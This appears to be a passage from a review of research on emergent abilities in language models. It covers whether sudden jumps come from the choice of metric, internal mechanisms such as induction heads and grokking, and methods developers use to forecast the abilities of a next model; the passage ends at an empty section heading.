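The translation result is weaker evidence than it looks. Researchers measured it with BLEU, which counts runs of one to four words that a translation shares with a reference version. If any of the four counts is zero, the whole score is zero, so even a perfect three-word translation scores zero. BLEU gives partial credit, but Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that it still drops sharply when a model's error rate rises only slightly.

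The phonetic task is harder for Schaeffer and colleagues to explain, because Wei shows that the loss, which has no cutoff, also bends sharply at a certain model size. Wei also points to tasks on which performance worsens over several increases in size, then suddenly improves. None of the metric changes they propose would obviously turn that into steady progress. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reported sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all.

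Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang (2025) of a much larger set of models, with 1,186 tested on six common benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. Scores changed gradually with model size and sometimes fell, and none of the twelve benchmarks showed the flat line and sudden rise of the 2022 charts. Most of the models in the 2022 survey came from a handful of flagship families, so the typical benchmark may never have behaved like the famous examples. However, if each family jumped at a different size, pooling thousands of models would make the overall trend look gradual.

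### Counting very rare successes

A small test set can make a weak ability look like no ability. With 100 questions and one attempt at each, the lowest score above zero is 1%. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, addressed this with a method called PassUntil. They have a model answer the same question repeatedly until it has succeeded once or twice, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts, and divide the successes by the attempts. A first success on attempt 20,000 gives an estimated pass rate of 1 in 20,000.

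This method keeps the original standard for a right answer, unlike a switch to partial credit. Hu and colleagues chose it because a substitute score that rises smoothly doesn't explain why the score people care about suddenly rises. The method doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Luck can affect other tasks too, so for one that asked the model to name a film from a row of emoji, the team removed titles that are ordinary words, such as *It*.

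Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. Some of the smaller models succeeded only about once in 100,000 attempts, but the pass rate rose steadily with size. The team fitted curves to the results from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used those curves to predict how the largest would do. On a set of programming problems, the predicted pass rate was 5.987% and the actual rate was 5.990%.

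That was the best of four such forecasts. The others missed by about 2%, 3% and 19% of the actual score. The target model was only 1.6 times as large as the biggest one used for the fit, while the size gap that made GPT-3's arithmetic look sudden was more than 13-fold. The experiment shows that scores near zero can contain a measurable trend, but it gives little evidence of how far ahead such a trend can be extrapolated.

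Pass rates also grew faster than the standard curve allows on five of eight tasks that asked models to learn an unusual pattern from examples. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, so there was too little data to tell. Hu and colleagues prove that a series of steps can't cause this acceleration if each step follows the standard curve, because progress on the whole task slows as the hardest step becomes the limit. They suggest instead that a model contains several internal mechanisms for a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. Their only evidence is that the resulting curve fits well. But if they are right, a developer who extrapolated from small models would underestimate larger ones, even with perfect measurements.

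A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries would score zero on an ordinary test, but it may already be useful to an attacker who can easily check whether an attempt has worked.

### Whether in-context learning explains the list

Other sceptics accepted the scores but questioned what they showed about the models. In "Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?" (2024), Lu and colleagues argued that most of the supposed new abilities were one ability, in-context learning, applied to different tasks. In-context learning means picking up a task from examples in the prompt. Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, give the example "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A model that answers 12 has worked out that it should add one to each sum.

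According to Berti and colleagues, Lu's team tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. One exception was the quiz on Hindu mythology, which mainly tests memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words. Models trained further to follow instructions (instruction tuning) could do many tasks without examples. But these were largely the same tasks that other models could do with examples, so Lu's team inferred that instruction tuning makes in-context learning easier to use and doesn't add new reasoning ability.

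A follow-up study supports part of this inference. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) instruction-tuned 90 models and found that their performance on a task correlated with how well the original models did when given examples. They concluded that pretraining data limits both kinds of model. But the correlation is modest evidence for a limit, because two versions of a model with the same pretraining would probably have similar strengths anyway. The experiments also used only models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, none of them trained for long reasoning.

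Even if Lu's team is right, much of the surprise would remain. In Bonial and colleagues' summary of the team's account, in-context learning grows more powerful with scale until it reaches a critical point for a particular task. To predict new abilities, a developer would still need to know which tasks will reach that point next.

The study's broader conclusions have not held up well. The University of Bath's press release about it, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024), said that language models were "highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills" as they grew, and called them "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". Models trained to reason at length have since proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Lu's team had not tested models with that kind of training, so its narrower finding, that instruction tuning added little to the models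 of the time, may well be correct, but it was a mistake to turn that finding into a forecast for the technology. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more careful in the same press release and said that the results did not mean AI was no threat at all.

Bonial and colleagues, who include one of Lu's co-authors, still defend a version of the theory. In an October 2026 revision, they extend it to models trained for reasoning, which they argue also extrapolate from patterns in their training and can't properly apply knowledge to new kinds of problem. Much of their evidence comes from older systems. They cite a test of recognising social blunders on which children aged 9 to 11 averaged 0.82 and the best models, from the Flan-T5 family, scored 0.4. Those models predate reasoning training. They also cite models that did worse at arithmetic in base nine than in base ten.

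They say it would count against their theory if a model could still apply its knowledge when the test had ruled out help from familiar patterns in its training data. A proof of a long-open conjecture looks like a good candidate, because nobody had written the answer down. But they exclude agents and models with tools from their claim, and many of the strongest mathematical results came from teams of agents working with proof checkers. The theory may still describe what a text-only model does by itself, but it offers little reassurance about systems that can write programs, run them and learn from the results.

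## Whether sudden changes also happen inside the models

A harsh metric can make steady progress look like a jump, but the model itself could still change suddenly. To look for such changes, researchers replace pass-or-fail scores with the probabilities that a model assigns, or they examine its internal workings. With a smooth measure, an abrupt change in a particular ability should disappear if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about that ability, but remain if it is emergent in the sense that Wei and colleagues intended.

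An ability can appear abruptly in two ways. A model may gain it within a small part of a single training run. Or a developer may train models of several sizes and find that only those above a certain size end up with the ability, which is what the 2022 charts seemed to show. A sudden change within a run shows that networks can learn in steps, but if models of every size gain the ability at about the same point in training, its appearance in a larger model is no surprise. If only the larger models have the ability when training ends, then size matters, but they may have learned it either abruptly or over months.

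### Induction heads

The classic example of a sudden change during training, from 2022, involves induction heads. Language models are built from layers, most of which contain several attention heads. For each token, an attention head weights the earlier tokens and passes along information from those with high weights. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. In a story that has already mentioned the Dursleys, it helps the model complete the name after "Durs".

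*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 models through training. It measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a passage than on the 50th, which covers more than learning a task from examples. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15, meaning the extra context made the right token at most 16% more likely. The difference rose to about 0.4, or about 49% more likely, while the models read their 2.5 billionth to 5 billionth tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for large models was 1% or 2% of training.

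Pass-or-fail marking can't explain this change, because loss is a continuous measure. The team also had evidence that induction heads caused it. An induction head normally depends on another head in an earlier layer, and models with only one layer never developed much in-context learning. When the team altered the design so that an induction head could form in a single layer, one-layer models did develop it. Removing the induction heads from small trained models took away much of their in-context learning, and in the simplest models almost all of it. The team did no removal experiments on large models and had only about 15 snapshots of their training, so the evidence for those models is correlational.

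Models of very different sizes went through this change after training on roughly the same amount of text, and ended with roughly the same score. So the sudden change during training did not produce a jump between model sizes, except between one-layer and two-layer models.

The timing can also be quite regular. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified version of the problem and finds that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the context length makes that time about four times as long, although the change is still sudden.

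### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and much later learns the rule behind them. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their experiments. The team trained small networks on problems such as modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 113-hour clock, 100 + 20 is 7. The networks soon made almost no errors on the training examples but could only guess on new ones. After many more passes through the same examples, they suddenly began to get the new ones right.

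Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. It turned each number x into an angle, 2πkx/113 for some whole number k, so that adding two numbers meant adding two angles. Going past a full circle takes care of subtracting 113. The network could combine the angles with standard identities such as:

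cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

The network then scored each possible answer by the cosine of the gap between that answer's angle and the combined angle. The right answer has no gap, so it scores 1. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so the network used several values of k to separate the right answer from its neighbours.

Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases. The network first memorised the examples. It then gradually built a general method that works with angles, while keeping the memorised answers, which training removed in the final phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that performance on new problems jumped only in this last phase because interference from the memorised answers had been masking the general method. The general method was therefore in place before performance jumped.

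This result supports part of each camp's position. The jump appeared in test loss, which gives partial credit, so the metric did not create it. But the mechanism behind the ability grew gradually. The researchers could measure that growth only after reverse-engineering a network that had already learned the rule.

Grokking may also be less common in language models. A clock of 113 hours has only 12,769 possible sums, and the networks trained on the same examples many times, whereas a language model trains on most of its text once or a few times. It might still get plenty of practice at a particular pattern, such as addition, long before it has learned the rest of its text well. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Abramov and colleagues produced grokking on questions requiring several real-world facts, after adding extra facts to the training data. This suggests that grokking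 is not limited to arithmetic, although it took the added facts to produce it here.

### A threshold in the loss

Most charts of emergence plot an ability against model size or training compute. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted it against pretraining loss. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size.

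On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than chance until their loss reached about 2.2. These were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems. Du and colleagues summarise this pattern as:

performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the loss, η is the threshold, 0 stands for guessing, and f(L) rises as the loss falls.

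This helps explain why different model families seem to gain an ability at different sizes. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives about the same loss for a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens as for one with 7 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. If Du and colleagues are right, two such models trained on the same kind of text should either both have the ability or both lack it. A chart of ability against size would wrongly suggest that size alone determines whether a model has the ability.

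The team checked whether the threshold came from the metric by measuring the probability that models gave to the correct option on MMLU and C-Eval. That probability still began to rise only at a loss of about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but before the threshold no model beat 0.75, the score a model gets by always giving each of four options a 25% chance. The early improvement may only mean that the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers.

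The team did not repeat this check on the mathematics problems, so exact-match scoring could still explain the flat stretch there. "Threshold" can also mislead, because scores climbed gradually after the long flat stretch, and a model just past the bend in the charts is only slightly better than one just before it. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this team's text and way of dividing it into tokens, so another developer couldn't use it.

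Average loss also doesn't always show what a model has learned. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their emergent abilities after a change in the training data. Equal loss seems to mean equal ability for similar models trained on the same data, but developers often change the data from one model to the next.

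### Models that differ only by chance

Models of the same size, trained in the same way, can end up with different abilities if their random seeds differ. The seed is a number that determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Large models are expensive, so developers usually train only one of each size, and published scaling curves rarely show how much depends on the seed.

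Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that did well and one that nearly always failed. As size increased, the proportion of successful models and their average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success.

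An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose a successful model scores 90%, a failed one scores 0%, and the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises smoothly from 9% to 81%, although no model scores 45%, the average at the middle size. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 0% to 90%, at one of four places. The jump is real for those models, but its location depends partly on chance, so another researcher who repeats the experiment may see it somewhere else.

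The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. Some of the change with size was also abrupt. Almost no model succeeded until it had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer. Many models above that minimum still failed, so an ability can become possible at a size well below the one at which it becomes common.

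A second experiment used real language models, but its results are harder to interpret. The team reset parts of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, then trained 80 copies with different seeds on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the data, the smaller models again split into two groups, one scoring near 0% and the other 25% or more. Guessing gives 25%, so a model that scored near 0% was failing to answer in the required format. Much of the difference between the groups was therefore whether they had learned how to answer a multiple-choice question.

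The third experiment tested grammar. To turn "the dog that can bark does sleep" into a question, an English speaker moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, "does", to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary verb would move "can" instead. The questions in the training data fitted both rules. With three layers, most models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules, so they applied neither consistently. Models with six layers were more consistent. Most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule.

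These results split into groups, but average training loss formed a single smooth cluster across 80 seeds, so a developer watching the loss couldn't tell which group a model belonged to. This is some evidence against the view that loss determines ability, though Zhao's models were much smaller than most of Du's, and chance may matter less in larger models.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* connects the effect of seeds to when models learn during training. Its experiments used Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Models abruptly learned tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, and did so at different times. Larger models learned these tasks earlier on average, and some of the smallest never did. If runs have a fixed length,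 a small model's training may end before it learns a task, so sudden learning within runs can produce a gap in ability between finished models.

The researchers also took attention patterns from the snapshot just after a model learned a task and inserted them into the snapshot just before. This restored most of the ability, which suggests that the earlier snapshot mainly lacked the right attention patterns. In a separate artificial task, giving the network the right attention pattern from the start made learning smooth and almost immediate. Another type of network learned the pattern about ten times more efficiently. How sudden an ability looks therefore depends partly on the network's design. However, these abilities were very narrow, since each test required the model to produce only one token after one prompt. There may also be signs before an ability appears. *The Kinetics of Training*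 (2026) reports that an internal precursor changes before an ability becomes visible in Pythia models.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat score below a supposed threshold can also hide a lot of change. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on six multiple-choice tasks on which jumps in performance had been reported. They measured the probability models gave the right option, and grouped the questions by how well models below the jump had done on them.

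Performance on the hardest questions fell as training compute increased, then rose. Performance on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again. These opposing trends roughly cancelled out below the threshold, so the overall score stayed flat. The overall score began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on the easy questions started improving again.

One MMLU question shows how a model can get worse by learning something. It asks test-takers to complete a sentence about which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave an average probability of only 18% to the right answer, "cold to hot without external energy". They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the word "doesn't". A model that knows some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses. A larger model that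 notices the negation can then improve quickly.

The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may exaggerate the pattern. They judged difficulty by the average score of all the models below the jump, and mid-sized models probably resemble that average more than the smallest or largest do. The hardest group would then tend to contain questions that mid-sized models happened to do badly on, and the easiest group questions they happened to do well on. This alone could produce curves with a dip or a hump in the middle. The thermodynamics example shows that the effect can have a real cause, but not how much of the overall pattern that cause explains.

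On Wu and Lo's smoother measure, the jump disappeared for a set of questions in Persian, but scores still rose sharply on MMLU and a multiple-choice arithmetic test. Wu and Lo acknowledge that their explanation may not cover every case of emergence.

### Many small steps that add up to a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Eric Michaud and colleagues, proposes an explanation for how a model's average loss could fall smoothly even if it learns some abilities abruptly. It supposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills, each of which the model either has or lacks, and that the model learns the most frequently needed skills first. If the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), the avoidable loss left after learning n skills is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. If the number of skills learned also grows in proportion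 to the number of parameters, this loss follows a power law in model size.

Suppose, for example, that each token requires exactly one skill, and that lacking it adds 1 to the loss on that token. Suppose also that the most common skill is needed for 1/2 of all tokens, the next for 1/6, the next for 1/12, and the kth for 1/(k × (k + 1)). These fractions add up to 1, and once a model has learned the n most common skills, its avoidable loss is exactly 1/(n + 1).

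| Skills learned | Avoidable loss | Drop from learning one more skill | Drop as a share of avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 33% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.0091 | 9% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.000099 | 1% |
| 999 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.1% |

Each skill here appears all at once, but the later steps are too small to see in the total. The corrected Chinchilla formula has an exponent of about 0.35 for model size, which would correspond to frequencies that fall more slowly, roughly as 1/k^1.35.

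If this theory is right, a smooth loss curve is no evidence that abilities improve smoothly. But sudden learning could still be predictable. Someone who knew how often each skill was needed could work out the order in which models would learn them and the model size each would require. In practice, nobody knows how often each skill is needed. The simple version of the theory also assumes that all skills take up about the same amount of a model's capacity and don't depend on one another. But a model that can't add single digits is unlikely to learn long addition, however often long addition is needed.

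Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such steps beneath a smooth loss curve. They tracked the loss on individual tokens and calculated how much of each change came from the parameters moving in different directions. They then grouped tokens whose loss fell at the same time because of movement in the same direction, assuming that these tokens needed the same skill.

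This method isolated the skill of carrying a one in a model with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. In its purest group, 97% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with at most 51% in groups based on the tokens' ordinary loss curves. More than a third of the method's groups improved suddenly after the overall curve had levelled off. A model with 40 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, also made sudden improvements on some points of grammar that its overall curve didn't show.

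However, a researcher who can split the loss in many ways may find a piece that seems to change suddenly. The result on carrying is more convincing than those on grammar because carrying is a skill anyone could have named in advance.

There is also evidence that how well a model learns facts can change abruptly with how often they appear in its training data. Berti and colleagues describe experiments by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Below a certain proportion of biographies, a model learned almost nothing from them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. There was a similar threshold in model size, and both thresholds appeared in the loss as well as in test scores. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a model's limited capacity, which it allocates where it reduces the loss most. A small model therefore reduces the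 loss more by using its capacity for ordinary text, and it learns the biographies only when they are common enough or it has capacity left over.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal assume that each piece of text draws on a random handful of skills and that a model's errors in understanding text are proportional to its avoidable loss. They derive that a larger model with 1/k of a smaller model's avoidable loss should handle combinations of k skills about as well as the smaller model handles single skills. Each skill fails about 1/k as often in the larger model, so a combination of k skills fails about as often as a single skill did in the smaller one.

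Halving the avoidable loss takes about 50 times as much compute, according to the corrected Chinchilla formula. On Arora and Goyal's account, that would make a model as good at pairs of skills as it had been at single skills, and about 2,500 times the original compute would make it as good at groups of four. With 1,000 skills there are about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four, so a model could come to handle many combinations that never appeared in its training text. The theory predicts steady progress with no sudden threshold, though people might still be surprised by what the model could do.

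If Michaud and colleagues are right, developers should look for a rare, dangerous skill that the model lacks entirely until it learns it. If Arora and Goyal are right, the model may already have all the skills a dangerous task requires, and developers should look for signs that it combines them more reliably as it grows. Both theories could be partly true, since a model has to learn skills before it can combine them.

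### Which of the reported jumps survive

Of the jumps reported in 2022, the one on MMLU has the best support, since both Du's team and Wu and Lo found it with measures based on probabilities. This affects how to read the list of 137 emergent abilities, 51 of which are MMLU subjects. Zhao's Qwen experiment suggests that the rise could partly reflect models learning to answer multiple-choice questions, in which case many of the 51 entries would reflect a single change. That can't explain the whole rise, because Du's team found that scores on a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format improved from the start. Sun and Wang found no sharp rise on MMLU, but they pooled many model families, which may have hidden one.

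The evidence on arithmetic is mixed. GPT-3's improvement looked gradual when Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, but scores on Wu and Lo's multiple-choice version still rose sharply. The two teams used different questions and models, so both results may be right. On the Persian questions, a better metric clearly removed the jump.

Induction heads and modular addition come closest to meeting Krakauer and colleagues' stricter standard, because researchers found an internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. According to Berti and colleagues, nobody has tested most of the 137 abilities in this way.

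Nearly all the detailed evidence also comes from small models. The largest model in the 2022 survey had about 17 times as many parameters as Du's largest. Zhao's largest had 1.5 billion, and the models in which researchers traced individual skills were even smaller. These studies are also about learning from text, whereas developers now rely on reinforcement learning to achieve much of the improvement in reasoning. We can't tell from them whether abilities learned that way also arrive in steps.

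## Whether developers can forecast what the next model will do

An ability that appears suddenly is less dangerous if developers know when to expect it. Developers also want forecasts for commercial reasons, because a large training run is too expensive to repeat if the result disappoints. The best-known public attempt to make such a forecast dates from 2023.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

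OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that the company made before the model had finished training, one of which was for its final loss. The team trained smaller models in the same way, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their losses, where C is compute and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. They measured loss on OpenAI's own program code, which was kept out of the training data. GPT-4's actual loss fell almost exactly on the curve, although the report shows this only in a chart and gives no numerical error.

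The other forecast was for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each group, the team predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−average(log pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

As with exact-match scores, a smooth curve of this kind can produce a rapid rise in the pass rate. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

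The method worked only for problems that every model, including the small ones, solved at least once in many attempts. OpenAI was therefore predicting how fast an existing ability would grow.

The report also includes a task on which extrapolation would have failed. Hindsight Neglect asks whether someone was right to take a bet. Taking a bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $100 is a good decision, even if the person then loses. The prompt contains solved examples, but in all of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so a model could learn to judge either the odds or the outcome. The two rules give different answers to the test question. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, larger models can do worse on tasks like this because they choose a tempting wrong answer more confidently. Earlier models had scored lower as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed that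 trend, so extrapolating from them would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

### Forecasting in two stages

Compute predicts loss much better than it predicts test scores, so many researchers forecast a score in two stages:

1. They train small models, measure each one's loss on the right answers to a benchmark's questions, and extend the resulting curve to the compute they plan to use.
2. They take models that already do the benchmark with varying success, fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score, and read off the score that matches the predicted loss.

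For example, suppose models trained with 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 operations have losses of 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9 on the right answers. Each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.75, so a model trained with 10^23 operations should have a loss of about 0.5. If existing models with that loss score 70%, the forecast is 70%. Any error in the predicted loss causes an error in the predicted score, which is largest where the S-shaped curve is steepest.

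Meta used this method for Llama 3 in 2024. It predicted the largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, from training runs of at most 10^22 operations. The final run took about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly 4,000 times as many, and the forecast was only slightly too low. For the second stage, Meta relied partly on its older Llama 2 models, which were trained with more compute than the small runs. A developer without such models might have had no data on the upper part of the curve.

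Akshita Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI used about 1% of the compute of two larger models to predict both models' accuracy on four multiple-choice tasks to within two percentage points. More recently, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) tested a version of Meta's formula on an unusual kind of model that gains parameters during training. A run with eight times the compute of the largest small-scale run matched the predicted curves for both loss and score. But the goal was only to match a version of GPT-3 from 2020, so the result is weak evidence about abilities at the frontier.

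### Forecasting from models that already exist

Most researchers cannot afford to train a series of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 public models from 21 families. They applied principal component analysis to the models' scores on standard benchmarks to find the weighted combinations of scores that best captured the differences between models. A single combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three accounted for about 97%. The first works as a measure of general ability, the second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

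Within a family, these measures rose steadily with the logarithm of training compute, though families differed in how much ability they gained from the same amount of compute. Ruan and colleagues could then use models from many families to fit a single S-shaped curve relating the three measures to the score on another task.

They fitted the curves to weaker models and tested them on stronger ones. Their four main test tasks, which included unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers, were all on the 2022 list of emergent abilities. With so many models, the supposed jumps looked like steep but smooth curves, and the forecasts had much smaller squared errors than forecasts based on compute alone. They also published their curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up well when they checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one from Meta with 405 billion parameters.

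This is strong evidence that many test scores depend on a few shared abilities. It is weaker evidence that a developer could have foreseen those scores before training, because the forecast for a new model uses its results on other benchmarks. A developer could estimate those results from compute, but only by assuming the new model will be as efficient as its predecessors. The method may be most useful just after training, when a developer can use it to estimate how a model will do on a test nobody has run yet. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for AI agents in this way, using only weaker models.

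### Forecasting an ability that no model has yet

If every existing model scores at chance on a task, developers have no trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made the ability appear earlier by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that had only seen examples in their prompts, and more fine-tuning data raised that threshold further.

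They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data and recorded the loss at which each amount made the ability appear. Then they fitted this curve:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

E is the loss at which the ability starts to appear, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

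Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. They could predict when an ability would start to appear up to 4.3 times ahead in compute for MMLU, 3.9 times for the GSM8K mathematics problems, 2.3 times for a grammar test and 1.9 times for a test of common sense. They acknowledge that this falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold range, but OpenAI was predicting an ability that its small models already had.

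Their standard for success was also fairly loose, since a prediction counted if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. The MMLU forecast used models trained with about 10^22 operations, and the ability appeared at about 5 × 10^22. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, that increase lowers the loss by only about 0.08 at 20 tokens per parameter. The comparison is rough because the formula was derived from models trained on different text, but it suggests that the permitted error was about as large as the gap the forecast had to cover. Many of the team's main predictions were much closer than 0.1.

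Another approach is to test whether a model recognises good work before it can produce any. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* measures how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert. A model that can't solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial step after reading everything that leads up to it. During a training run, forecasts based on such measures predicted performance at 18 times the compute used so far, with about half the error of existing methods.

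Researchers can also look for early signs inside the model. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports using an earlier change in the network to predict when induction heads would form in individual training runs. The forecasts passed a preregistered blind test. To count false alarms, the researchers also set up runs in which the ability could not develop, by removing the necessary data or changing the network's design.

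Monitoring a model's internal changes during training is the closest thing to an early warning of a sudden new ability, but developers have to know which change to look for. Researchers have studied induction heads for years, but nobody knows the equivalent signs for hacking skill. This method also can't give a warning before training begins. At that stage, the best possible forecast may be a probability, since *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found that identical models with different random seeds learned the same ability at different times.

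### Why test scores are harder to predict than loss

The usual way of marking multiple-choice tests discards information that would help a forecaster. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced this loss across five model families and twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*. They first measured the probability a model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, this probability rose reliably with compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they measured it relative to the listed options only, that share of questions fell to about 40%. The share fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

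The wrong options cause the drop. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the three wrong options get 0.2 each, but incorrectly if one gets 0.5 and the others get 0.05 each. A forecaster who predicted the 0.4 exactly still wouldn't know whether the model would answer correctly. As models grow, probability can move from one wrong option to another, and averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out these shifts.

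Three of the researchers also wrote the 2023 paper that called emergent abilities a mirage. That paper used the Brier score to make some jumps disappear. In the later study, the Brier score did little to restore the relationship with compute, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options. A metric can therefore remove a jump without making the score easy to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but they don't know whether anyone can do this accurately.

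Irregular results are also common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. Performance improved regularly enough to fit a simple curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores changed direction, jumped, fluctuated widely, showed no trend or fell as loss improved.

Small changes in an experiment could alter the pattern. On a common-sense test called CommonsenseQA, one research group's models improved regularly and another's did not. The two groups' setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On a reading test, one group's models showed no trend, apparently because their losses were too similar to show one. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers should check whether a scaling law holds in their own setting before relying on it. The 39% figure comes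 from a single study of fairly small models, so it's not a good estimate of how often a leading developer's forecasts would fail.

More recent work suggests that some of the failures are avoidable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models need careful tuning of hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the parameters. The team could not reliably find a scaling law for loss when it tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but with 256 it found an accurate one using models with only 4 to 34 million parameters. However, when the researchers repeated the fit with different samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes.

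Forecasters also don't have to assume that every task follows the same kind of curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on other models' published training histories. It predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves. An irregular pattern may therefore still be predictable. However, the network needs a model's earlier results, so it is little help in forecasting a model that nobody has started to train.

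### How past forecasts turned out

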